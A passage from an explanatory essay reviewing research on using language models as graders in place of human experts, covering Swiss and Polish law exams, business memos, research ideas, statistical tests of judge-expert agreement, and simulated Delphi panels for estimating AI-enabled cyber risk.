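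### Swiss law exams

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 340 exams at the University of Zurich's law faculty. Models answered the open questions, and a model judge scored each answer by how fully it matched a reference answer. The judge's system message was "Act as a Judge specializing in the evaluation of Swiss law schools exams." The rest of the prompt was a detailed marking guide, under which the judge had to award marks in proportion to the points covered, expect exact citations of statutes, and penalize additions unless it was certain they were correct and relevant. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training revised the guide until they were satisfied with GPT-4o's grading.

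Three legal experts, all coauthors of the paper, then scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10, which took each about ten hours. They judged the law and legal reasoning against a written solution, which left little room for personal taste. Even so, any two experts differed by almost two points on average, and their weighted kappa was only 0.49.

To test whether a judge could replace one of these experts, the researchers left out one expert at a time and checked whether the judge's score or that expert's was closer to the average of the other two. If the other two average 6, the third expert gives 8 and the judge gives 5, the judge is closer. Three experts and 50 answers make 150 comparisons. A judge passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the experts, which here means two of the three. Nine of the 12 judge settings passed. The table shows a selection of them, along with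 a grader that ignores the answers.

| Judge | Comparisons won | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | Yes |
| Lowest score from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B | 71% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 66% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | No |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | No |
| Gives every answer 3 out of 10 | 51% | No |

In the last row, Qwen3-32B had the examiner persona, the marking guide and the solution, yet it won only about three more of the 150 comparisons than a grader who gives everyone a 3.

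GPT-4o's main fault was leniency, which explains why taking the lowest of three models' scores helped. An answer then gets a high score only if all three models give it one. But Fan and colleagues chose this method after comparing it with others on the same 50 answers, so some of its advantage may be luck. They would need a new set of expert scores to find out how much.

They also report that Qwen3-32B favoured its own answers, giving them an average of 57 out of 100, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave them 46 and 45. However, Qwen3-32B also scored GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, higher than the other two judges did, and by a wider margin (52, against 35 and 39). The three judges' scores for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, were within two points of one another. Qwen3-32B seems to have been lenient towards weak answers in general, which may account for much of the apparent self-preference.

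The judges' scores matched the experts' less closely when a person had written the answer. Law students write briefly under time pressure, and the researchers had designed the marking guide for model answers. A judge that passes this test can therefore grade models' answers, but it may not be able to tell whether a model writes better answers than a lawyer.

### A Polish judgment

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment from a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik (a much smaller Polish model) take this exam with the help of a legal database. The official committee marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

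Each cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second:

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
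| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The two sets of marks for GPT-4.1 differ by 51 points, 50 of which come from legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. GPT-4o's marks for language were within a point of the committee's for two of the three judgments. The committee failed all three candidates, but GPT-4o would have passed them, as the pass mark is 50.

The committee found that the judgments cited provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist, including an Article 514(4) of the procurement law, but GPT-4o gave them nearly full marks for the use of law. Karp and colleagues report that even the committee at first thought the judgments looked legally valid, and found the faults only on closer reading. GPT-4o's comments dealt mostly with surface features.

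This very small test used three judgments on one case and a judge model that is now old, so it can't support a title as general as "LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad". The committee probably also knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher. The published account of its criticisms is contradictory, since Claude was faulted for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several when the case needed one. But these problems don't come close to explaining a difference of 28 points out of 30 on the use of law in all three judgments.

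### Why did the same judge do so much worse in Poland?

GPT-4o had a persona and a correct solution in both studies, so neither the persona nor the solution can explain the difference. The marking instructions are a more likely cause. The Swiss guide included rules for deducting marks for missing points. Under the Polish criteria, GPT-4o had to assess, among other things, whether a judgment used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", which it could do only by checking each provision.

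Length may matter too. The Swiss solutions average about 250 words, while Claude's Polish judgment ran to more than 3,500. A text that long contains many claims that are not in the solution, which the judge has to assess without help. Language may also matter, since the models wrote their judgments in Polish and the Swiss exams were in German and English. No study has separated these explanations, but researchers could start by regrading the three Polish judgments with a guide as detailed as the Swiss one.

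The Swiss material, like MedQADE, would suit a test of the persona's effect because a single sentence assigns the role and expert scores already exist. But with 50 answers, the test could detect only a large effect.

### Business decisions

Business experts have fewer set rules to agree on than legal experts, so their judgments depend more on taste. Arnal and colleagues recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management for their *EuroExec* benchmark. The experts wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers. Six models answered every task, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. The graders scored five qualities of each answer from 1 to 5, filled in a checklist that the task's author had written, and ranked the six answers.

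One task is to write a memo to the board of a German grocery chain, recommending one of three ways to raise profits and sales. Two experts scored the quality of one model's memo very differently. One gave it 5 for communication and 5 for how actionable it was, and the other gave it 2 for each. But they nearly agreed on the checklist, which covered specifics such as the investment required and the effect on labour costs, giving the memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Across the whole benchmark, experts also agreed more on the checklists than on quality, with a correlation between two experts of 0.52 for the checklists and 0.29 for the quality scores.

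DeepSeek v4-Pro then graded all the answers in the same three ways. The prompt isn't public, so nobody outside the project can tell whether it included a persona. The table gives Kendall's tau for the order in which the graders placed the six answers:

| Order based on | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
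| Quality scores | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

By all three methods, the judge agreed with an individual expert more than another expert did. Its average scores also put the six models in the same order as the experts' averages, but it exaggerated the differences between the models. The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Fable 5, received an average quality score of 4.54 from the judge and 4.14 from the experts. The lowest-scoring, Mistral Large, received 2.72 from the judge and 3.04 from the experts, so the gap between the two models was 1.82 points for the judge and 1.10 for the experts.

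On the checklists, the judge graded all six models more strictly than the experts did. The difference was 0.9 percentage points for Fable 5 and, except for GPT-5.5, grew as the models got weaker, reaching 10.6 points for Mistral Large. Arnal and colleagues count an answer as solving its task only if it meets at least 60% of the checklist and averages at least 3 for quality. A judge this strict would reject some answers that the experts accept, even though it ranks the models correctly.

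The judge's high correlation with the experts may arise because it is more consistent than any one of them. Two experts with different quirks can each agree more with a consistent grader than with each other, whether or not that grader has better judgment. The researchers treat the correlation as an artifact of the judge's exaggerated scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the answers.

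The experts also wrote answers to 33 of the tasks, and other experts graded these without knowing who had written them. The human answers solved 92% of the tasks, while Fable 5 solved 39% of the same ones. Arnal and colleagues report no scores from DeepSeek for the human answers. Such scores would be useful because the Swiss judges struggled with human writing, and a judge that can rank six models might still prefer a fluent model's memo to the one an experienced executive would sign.

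Ten of the experts and 74 of the tasks came from finance. The finance experts contradicted one another on checklist items less often than experts in any other field, so finance may be one of the easier fields for a judge. The published comparison doesn't break down the judge's agreement by field.

### Research ideas

An untried research idea has no result to check a judgement against. Experts can assess whether the reasoning is sound, but whether the problem is important or the idea is original depends partly on taste. *InsightPro* covers untried ideas in AI research. In it, GPT-6 Astra matched three experts slightly better than they matched one another (0.59 against 0.57), but it agreed with them less well on soundness.

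The model judges in *InsightPro* scored each idea for contribution, importance, soundness and novelty. They had related papers to read for the first three criteria but judged novelty from the idea alone. The paper describes the criteria and reading material in detail but mentions no expert role for the judges.

*InsightPro* found that the soundness scores mainly reflected how detailed an idea's description was. Each idea begins as a short card, which a model can expand into a longer plan with technical details and examples while leaving the core idea unchanged. Soundness scores rose after this expansion. The increase is partly fair, because the criterion covers whether the key assumptions are clear, and a longer text can state more of them. But an expert who sees that an idea rests on a false assumption won't consider it sounder because its description is longer.

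A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the same ideas in the main evaluation. Across the systems tested, Astra gave its own ideas an average of 3.7 out of 5 for soundness, while Opus gave them 3.4. For ideas from each of the other four models, the two judges' averages differed by about 0.1 or less. Astra may have favoured its own reasoning. But it was also slightly harsher than Opus on the weakest model's ideas, so it may instead use more of the scale, as DeepSeek did with business memos. Experts would have to score ideas from each model to show which explanation is right.

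The two judges disagreed even when there was a published answer. In another test, systems proposed ideas using only papers from before a cutoff date, and the judges decided whether any proposal resembled a later paper. Astra found a match in research direction more often than Opus for all 12 systems, by 9 to 27 percentage points. For IdeaScientist, an earlier system, Astra found a match for 67% of the papers and Opus for 40%. Both judges still put the same two systems at the top.

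### Where judges do well, and how little expert data there is

In business and science, the judges were better at ranking models than at deciding how good an answer was. As with the medical judges, the errors in their scores went in different directions. DeepSeek exaggerated the differences that business experts saw, while GPT-4o scored the best and worst Polish judgments almost the same, despite a 29-point difference between them.

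Rank correlation does not reveal such errors or consistent leniency. GPT-4o and the Polish committee put two of the three pairs of judgments in the same order and the third in the opposite order, so their Kendall's tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. That is almost the same as the 0.34 between two business experts, though GPT-4o passed every candidate that the committee failed. Three judgments are too few for the figure to mean much by itself.

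Judges also don't always match experts better on facts than on taste. The business judge agreed with experts most closely on checklists of specific points, but GPT-4o was close to the Polish committee on style and furthest from it on the law. As in medicine, judges do better when someone has listed what to look for. A checklist can include the cost of opening stores in Italy, but it can't list every article of law that a model might invent.

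| Study | What the experts judged | Expert role in the judge's prompt | Experts | Material that both graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fan and colleagues | Law and reasoning, against a solution | Yes | 3 | 50 answers |
| Karp and colleagues | Law, reasoning and style | Yes | One committee | 3 judgments |
| Arnal and colleagues | Facts, reasoning and presentation | Not published | 47, two per answer | Six answers to each of 413 tasks |
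| *InsightPro* | Reasoning, importance and originality | None mentioned | 3 | 72 ideas |

None of the four studies compared its judge with and without an expert role, so they don't show whether the role helps. Only the business study is large. With 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 has a margin of error that runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.72, so Astra's lead of 0.02 over the experts' own agreement could easily be chance. The 50 Swiss answers cover 32 areas of law, fewer than two per area on average, so a judge could be very poor at tax law and still pass.

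## Is a judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other good enough?

Researchers often conclude that a judge can take an expert's place when it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a typical example, uses such agreement to support scoring the whole benchmark with its judge. On one of three measures, the judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the combined labels of five experts, while pairs of experts had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91. The judge was also within the experts' range on the other two measures.

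There is a good case for this reasoning. Nobody expects a newly hired dietitian to agree with her colleagues more than they agree with one another. Researchers can't hire a perfect grader, so they have to choose between the judge and another expert, who would also make mistakes. If both would agree with the existing experts equally often, hiring the expert seems to add only cost.

### How close to the consensus must a judge be?

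Suppose each expert's score is the consensus plus that expert's own random error, where the consensus is the average score that a very large panel would give. If two experts' scores correlate at R, a share R of the variation in each expert's scores comes from the consensus, and one expert correlates with the consensus at √R. Now suppose a judge correlates with the consensus at c, and its errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. Then:

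correlation between the judge and one expert = c × √R

The judge's agreement with an expert (c × √R) is at least as high as the agreement between two experts (R) if c is at least √R. So the more the experts disagree, the easier it is for the judge to pass.

| Correlation between two experts (R) | What the judge needs with the consensus (√R) | What the average of five experts achieves |
| --- | --- | --- |
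| 0.29 (*EuroExec*, quality scores) | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 0.52 (*EuroExec*, checklists) | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.54 is low enough for a judge to pass while ignoring most of what the experts care about. Suppose the consensus on business memos depends on presentation and soundness, which are unrelated, and presentation accounts for 29% of the variation in the consensus. A judge that measured presentation perfectly and ignored soundness would correlate with the consensus at √0.29 = 0.54, and would pass. When R is 0.90, a judge can't pass if it ignores anything important to the consensus. The argument is therefore much stronger for the benchmark on scientific laws, where the experts mostly agreed, than for executive memos.

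A single expert also correlates with the consensus at only 0.54, so a judge that passes is as good a guide to the consensus as one expert, if the assumptions hold. A judge can even be a better guide. One that correlated with the consensus at 0.80 would correlate with each expert at 0.43, above the 0.29 between two experts. Under these assumptions, it follows from such figures that the judge represents the average human better than a single evaluator does. Arnal and colleagues call that conclusion "wrong-headed", but any objection has to be to the assumptions.

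The weakest assumption is that a judge's errors are as harmless as an expert's. Random errors cancel when several experts grade the same answer, which is why five experts reach 0.82 and two, the number *EuroExec* used per answer, reach 0.67. Running the same judge five times removes only the part of its error that varies between runs. If it prefers long answers, that bias will affect every run and will not average out over 400 tasks. A judge that barely passes can therefore replace one expert on one answer, but it is a poor replacement for a panel or for the many experts who would otherwise share the grading of a benchmark.

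### The alternative annotator test

Two agreement figures can also look equal by chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the common argument into a statistical test. It needs at least three human graders, and they suggest 50 to 100 items. It is the leave-one-out test that Fan and colleagues used on Swiss law exams. With three dietitians who each pass or fail the same 100 answers, it works as follows:

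1. **Leave out one dietitian.** On each answer, compare her verdict and the judge's with the verdicts of the other two. Whichever matches more of them is ahead.
2. **Work out how often each does at least as well as the other.** Suppose she is ahead on 22 answers, the judge is ahead on 18, and they tie on 60. Ties count for both, so she does at least as well on 82% and the judge on 78%.
3. **Allow a margin for her cost.** Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd workers. The judge beats her if its 78% is significantly higher than 82% − 20% = 62%. Here p is about 0.007, so it does.
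4. **Repeat with each of the others left out, and count the wins.** After a correction for running several tests, the judge needs two wins out of three to pass.

In this example the judge beats the dietitian even though she was ahead more often. With enough answers, it could beat her even if she were ahead on 39% of them and it were ahead on only 20%. A pass therefore means that the judge is not much worse than most of the experts at matching their colleagues, with the margin setting how much worse it can be.

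The margin has a large effect on the result. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models on ten datasets. With a margin below 5 points, every model failed on all but one dataset, and above 30 points nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset. They suggest the largest margin for experts because experts are expensive and hard to recruit. That makes sense for a research budget, but experts are also expensive in the fields where mistakes do the most harm, so the suggested margins make it easiest for the judge to pass in medicine and law. They do say that the choice of margin should reflect the consequences of mistakes, and that researchers can require more wins when the stakes are high. A hospital should probably set the margin at or near zero for anything that affects safety.

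A judge can also pass without evaluating anything. On the news summaries in SummEval, the experts' majority score for consistency with the article was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the summaries. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a "lazy judge" that gives every summary a 5 would pass, because it would tie with the experts so often. They therefore give more weight to items with rare scores, so that the few bad summaries count as much as the many good ones.

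*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that doesn't need the same people to grade every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether disagreement among the three rises by more than about 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of the 201 combinations tested. But when the humans hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.1, even a judge that labelled at random sometimes passed. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test unless human agreement is at least 0.2.

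They also provide the best evidence in the judges' favour. One of their datasets, a set of photographs to classify, has known correct labels, and the average human matched them 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed, so passing was an excellent sign of accuracy on this task. But people also agreed strongly on this task (0.88) and were nearly always right, which is when agreement should be most informative.

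### When disagreement is information

So far, every difference between experts has counted as random error. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences in professional judgment. Their nine experts, from language-technology research and the IT industry, scored 438 business proposals on six qualities. The experts also described their backgrounds, criteria and their reasoning on a few examples. The researchers then tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, reproduce each expert's scores.

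One method edited the model's weights using a few of the expert's scores and a description of the expert. Adding the expert's own criteria to a description of their background lowered the share of exact matches with the expert's scores for seven of the nine experts, usually by less than five percentage points but in one case by 13. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalizations.

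Written criteria did help judges in the medical studies, but those criteria named specific things to look for in an answer. A judge given a description of how someone weighs originality still has to recognize originality on its own. A larger model might also have made better use of the descriptions.

The model matched experts' scores 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to innovativeness requiring outside knowledge and value judgments that a proposal's text doesn't supply. That can't be the whole explanation, because random guessing would do better than 4% on any ordinary rating scale. The model was probably much too generous or much too harsh about innovation, the same problem of strictness that affects judges in medicine and law.

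Some experts scored proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. If the result holds up, it partly undermines their interpretation, because an expert with a different but legitimate standard should apply it consistently. A score that changes within three months looks more like noise.

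Researchers can have each expert grade some answers twice to tell whether experts disagree because they hold different standards or because they score inconsistently. If two dietitians each give the same scores both times but still differ from each other, they have different standards, and averaging their scores produces a standard that neither holds. If their own scores change between gradings, averaging is the right remedy.

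The distinction matters most when only one expert notices a danger. Suppose two dietitians pass the chatbot's advice about skipping breakfast and the third fails it because the man takes insulin. In the alternative annotator test, a judge that passes the advice beats the third dietitian on this answer and ties with the other two, while a judge that catches the danger ties with all three. A judge therefore does slightly better on the test by missing the danger. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict or, for numerical scores, the average. They suggest giving minority verdicts more weight in tasks such as spotting hate speech, where often only one grader recognizes the offence.

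Omar and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated two groups of graders with different views. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel, even if it made fewer errors than the humans. The researchers recommend testing a judge against each group separately when both views matter. For safety, the disagreement may be the most useful result, since an answer that one in three dietitians considers dangerous deserves further review.

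### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which raters agree with each other, or one rater gives the same verdict twice. Validity is the extent to which the verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure. Verdicts with very low reliability can't have much validity, because they are mostly noise. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. If every judge rewards length, for example, they will agree with one another but misjudge quality.

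The same can happen between model judges and people. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that both favour answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. When a fake reference misleads both, their agreement rises. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human labels can detect errors the judge shares with the humans. Narayanan points out that correcting for noise doesn't help either, because two panels can both be reliable and still disagree.

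It is possible to calculate how much agreement leaves open. Suppose the expert consensus correlates with the truth at v and the judge correlates with the consensus at c. The judge's correlation with the truth must then lie within this range:

c × v ± √((1 − c²)(1 − v²))

If v is 0.80 and c is 0.54, the range runs from −0.07 to 0.94, so a judge that barely passes on scores like *EuroExec*'s could be useless or better than the experts' consensus. If c is 0.95, the range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.95. High agreement with a trustworthy consensus is therefore evidence of validity, but matching experts who rarely agree is only weak evidence.

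In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, three model judges agreed with one another about how comprehensive a legal analysis was far more than three human annotators did (an alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But each judge's scores correlated with the humans' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper sensibly warns against replacing the humans with the judges. Because the humans agreed so little, though, their average is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5. The study therefore can't show whether the judges or the humans were closer to the right answer.

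### What else to check

A first check is whether the judge matches experts when they agree with each other. If experts disagree only about borderline cases, a good judge should rarely contradict them when they are unanimous. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted chatbots' replies to users who disagreed with them into four categories. Its kappa with an expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between two experts. But when both experts chose the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. A kappa of 0.52 requires an agreement rate of at least 52%, so the judge did worse on these clear cases than it did overall. The clear cases came from a smaller sample, which may explain some of the difference. With only two categories, for whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, the judge matched the experts 85.2% of the time when they agreed.

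The definition of agreement needs the same scrutiny. Li and colleagues' review of 134 healthcare studies describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. A developer who reported only the first figure would make a mediocre judge look good.

Results for each criterion can reveal failures that a total hides. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o passed overall on replies to questions from LGBTQ teenagers, which experts had assessed on ten criteria. Every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the ten criteria. Models had trouble with completeness, as judges of medical answers also tend to. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, both warning signs of melanoma.

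Planted errors test validity more directly, because the researcher knows the right verdict in advance. The researcher can delete the sentence about insulin from an answer that dietitians have approved, then check whether the judge's verdict changes. A second edit should change only the style, to check that the verdict stays the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of edit on seven judges in four fields. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of style, so they would have done well on a test of consistency alone, but they scored only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. Similarly, Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers had altered the concepts.

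Such a test can be useful even if it is fairly small. If a judge catches all of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 10%, or below 3% if it catches all of 100. But the test covers only errors that someone thought to plant. If no dietitian on the project thinks of insulin, the test won't check whether the judge notices a missing insulin warning.

Outcomes can reveal errors that experts share, because outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. A later biopsy can show whether a judge was right to approve a diagnosis, and a patient's glucose readings can show whether advice about breakfast was safe for him. For cases with known answers, Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that compares the judge and each human with those answers and sets the margin to zero. But outcomes often take a long time to arrive, and many answers never have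 one. A legal memo may never reach a court, and if a man ignores bad advice about his insulin, no outcome will show that the advice was dangerous.

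## Can a panel of simulated experts replace a human panel?

A model judge that matches one expert cannot replace a panel, because one expert can miss a danger that a colleague would notice. Some researchers therefore simulate a panel by giving copies of a model different expert personas and combining their answers. The most thorough attempts copy the Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s. It is now standard for estimating risks that nobody can measure directly.

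In a Delphi study, every expert reads the same briefing and writes an estimate, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their estimates. In the simulated version, each expert is a copy of a model given its own persona, and another copy acts as the facilitator.

### Many estimates and few experts

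AI risk assessment is an obvious place to try a simulated panel. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the harm an AI system could help someone do. For a ransomware attack, experts estimate how many criminals would try it, how often, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage each success would cause. They do this for AI systems at about five levels of ability. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field.

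*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to give up to 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each, in two rounds. They used the human panel for that scenario only and relied on simulated experts for the other eight.

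In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later repeated the ransomware study with simulated panels. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, even a moderately good substitute would be useful.

### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the probability that a criminal with a given AI system will succeed, so a simulated panel's estimate of it cannot be checked against a true value. Lorenz and Fritz therefore began with the measured success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked a panel to predict it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. The five personas were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

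| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Average error in points (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average of the other scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good predictions, and they don't seem to come from memory. When the researchers asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without any context, the errors were about three to four times as large. The panels also used the evidence they received. With the names of the agents and benchmarks removed, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30. (A negative figure is less odd than it looks. Hiding a strong agent's score lowers the average of the rest, so a panel with nothing else to go on will guess low for strong agents and high for weak ones.)

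The BountyBench correlation slightly overstates how well the panels predicted results. Agents found 0% to 12.5% of the bugs in that benchmark but fixed 25% to 90% of them, so anyone who knows that fixing is easier than finding can get a high correlation. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

The test also provides little evidence about Delphi or personas, because each panel answered once, with no feedback or revision, and was not compared with a model that had no persona. It does show that two frontier models can make sensible numerical predictions about cybersecurity when they have relevant evidence. The panels were less good at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

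### Comparison with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In the first, by Murray and others, two human panels had estimated the chance that someone could develop working malware with an AI system's help. GPT-5.1's simulated panel came within 5.0 percentage points of one human panel (Panel A) on average, while the two human panels differed by 16.6 points.

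This doesn't show that a simulated panel does better than a human one, because nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Panel A, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B. Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from Panel A. The biggest gap between models and humans was on a question about an AI system that could solve one particular hacking puzzle, where the simulated panels gave 51% to 61% and the human panels 30% to 39%. The human experts had pointed out that the puzzle took people a long time to solve but wasn't technically difficult. The models may have treated the long solving time as a sign of difficulty.

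In the ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but not on counts. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI system, after feedback:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Two panels can differ more on a count than on a probability, because only the probability is capped at 100%. Both models listed similar obstacles for the criminals, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but reached very different numbers. A reader could not have used the panels' reasons to decide which number to believe.

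The remaining study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both simulated panels predicted about 65 millimetres and the human experts predicted 120. For 2300, the two simulated panels' predictions differed by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, simulated panels were closest to the human experts when there was a known baseline nearby and furthest from them when they had to extrapolate. The human experts were also least certain about these extrapolations, but those are often the estimates people convene a panel to get.

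### One misreading, four times out of five

A simulated panel can go wrong by interpreting an ambiguous question differently from human experts, as happened in the ransomware study. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. One question was about the average ransom, but it was unclear whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts estimated the average for victims who pay. On both models, four of the five personas instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims.

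The exception on both models was the defensive security specialist. This may mean that the persona mattered, although the two models would share the same exception by chance one time in five. Feedback then made the Opus panel worse. After the facilitator noted in a summary that one expert's estimate was notably higher, the specialist lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was "an outlier on the high side". GPT-5.1's specialist kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing ransom size with the chance of payment.

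After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz present this as an advantage of simulated panels, since a badly worded question can be corrected without reconvening busy people. That's fair, but the human estimates had made the gap visible. A developer with only the Opus panel would have seen four of the five simulated experts in close agreement and the fifth moving toward their view.

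### What did the personas add?

Lorenz and Fritz also reran the malware study with five identical "superforecaster" personas, which emphasized careful reasoning about probabilities over knowledge of security. This changed the estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Since GPT-5.1's security specialists were 5.0 points from Panel A, its superforecasters must have been between 2.0 and 8.0 points away. Even at 8.0 points, they were closer to Panel A than Panel B was, although their personas included no expertise in security.

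This comparison measures how far the estimates moved, not whether they became more accurate, and both versions used some kind of persona. Still, the small shift fits Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that the choice of profession has little effect on accuracy.

The ransomware study allows a more direct comparison between the effect of the persona and the effect of the model:

| Average difference per question | Before feedback | After feedback |
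| --- | --- | --- |
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Switching models changed the estimates twice as much as switching personas did. After feedback, it changed them almost nine times as much, because personas on the same model then gave nearly the same estimates. This matches what He and colleagues found with tutoring messages.

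The personas were easier to see in the written explanations than in the numbers. GPT-5.1 mentioned its role or background in 19% of its explanations and Opus in 10%, while the human experts never did. The numbers were almost the same across personas, but a reader could easily take the explanations as evidence of five different points of view.

### How many opinions is a panel worth?

A panel of personas, like repeated runs of a single judge, can average out only the errors that its members don't share. For example, if a model doesn't connect skipping breakfast while on insulin with low blood sugar, five dietitian personas run on that model will probably all approve the same dangerous answer.

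The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The random error in their average, measured as variance, is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of one expert. For m fully independent experts, it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five votes and a correlation of r = 0.8, m = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.2. Adding more votes hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here, so a hundred personas would give about the same m as five.

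In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate, using 2.5 million answers to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors correlated at 0.91 between answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The 15 models were small and could not reason at length, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models, but the task is close to what a Delphi panel does.

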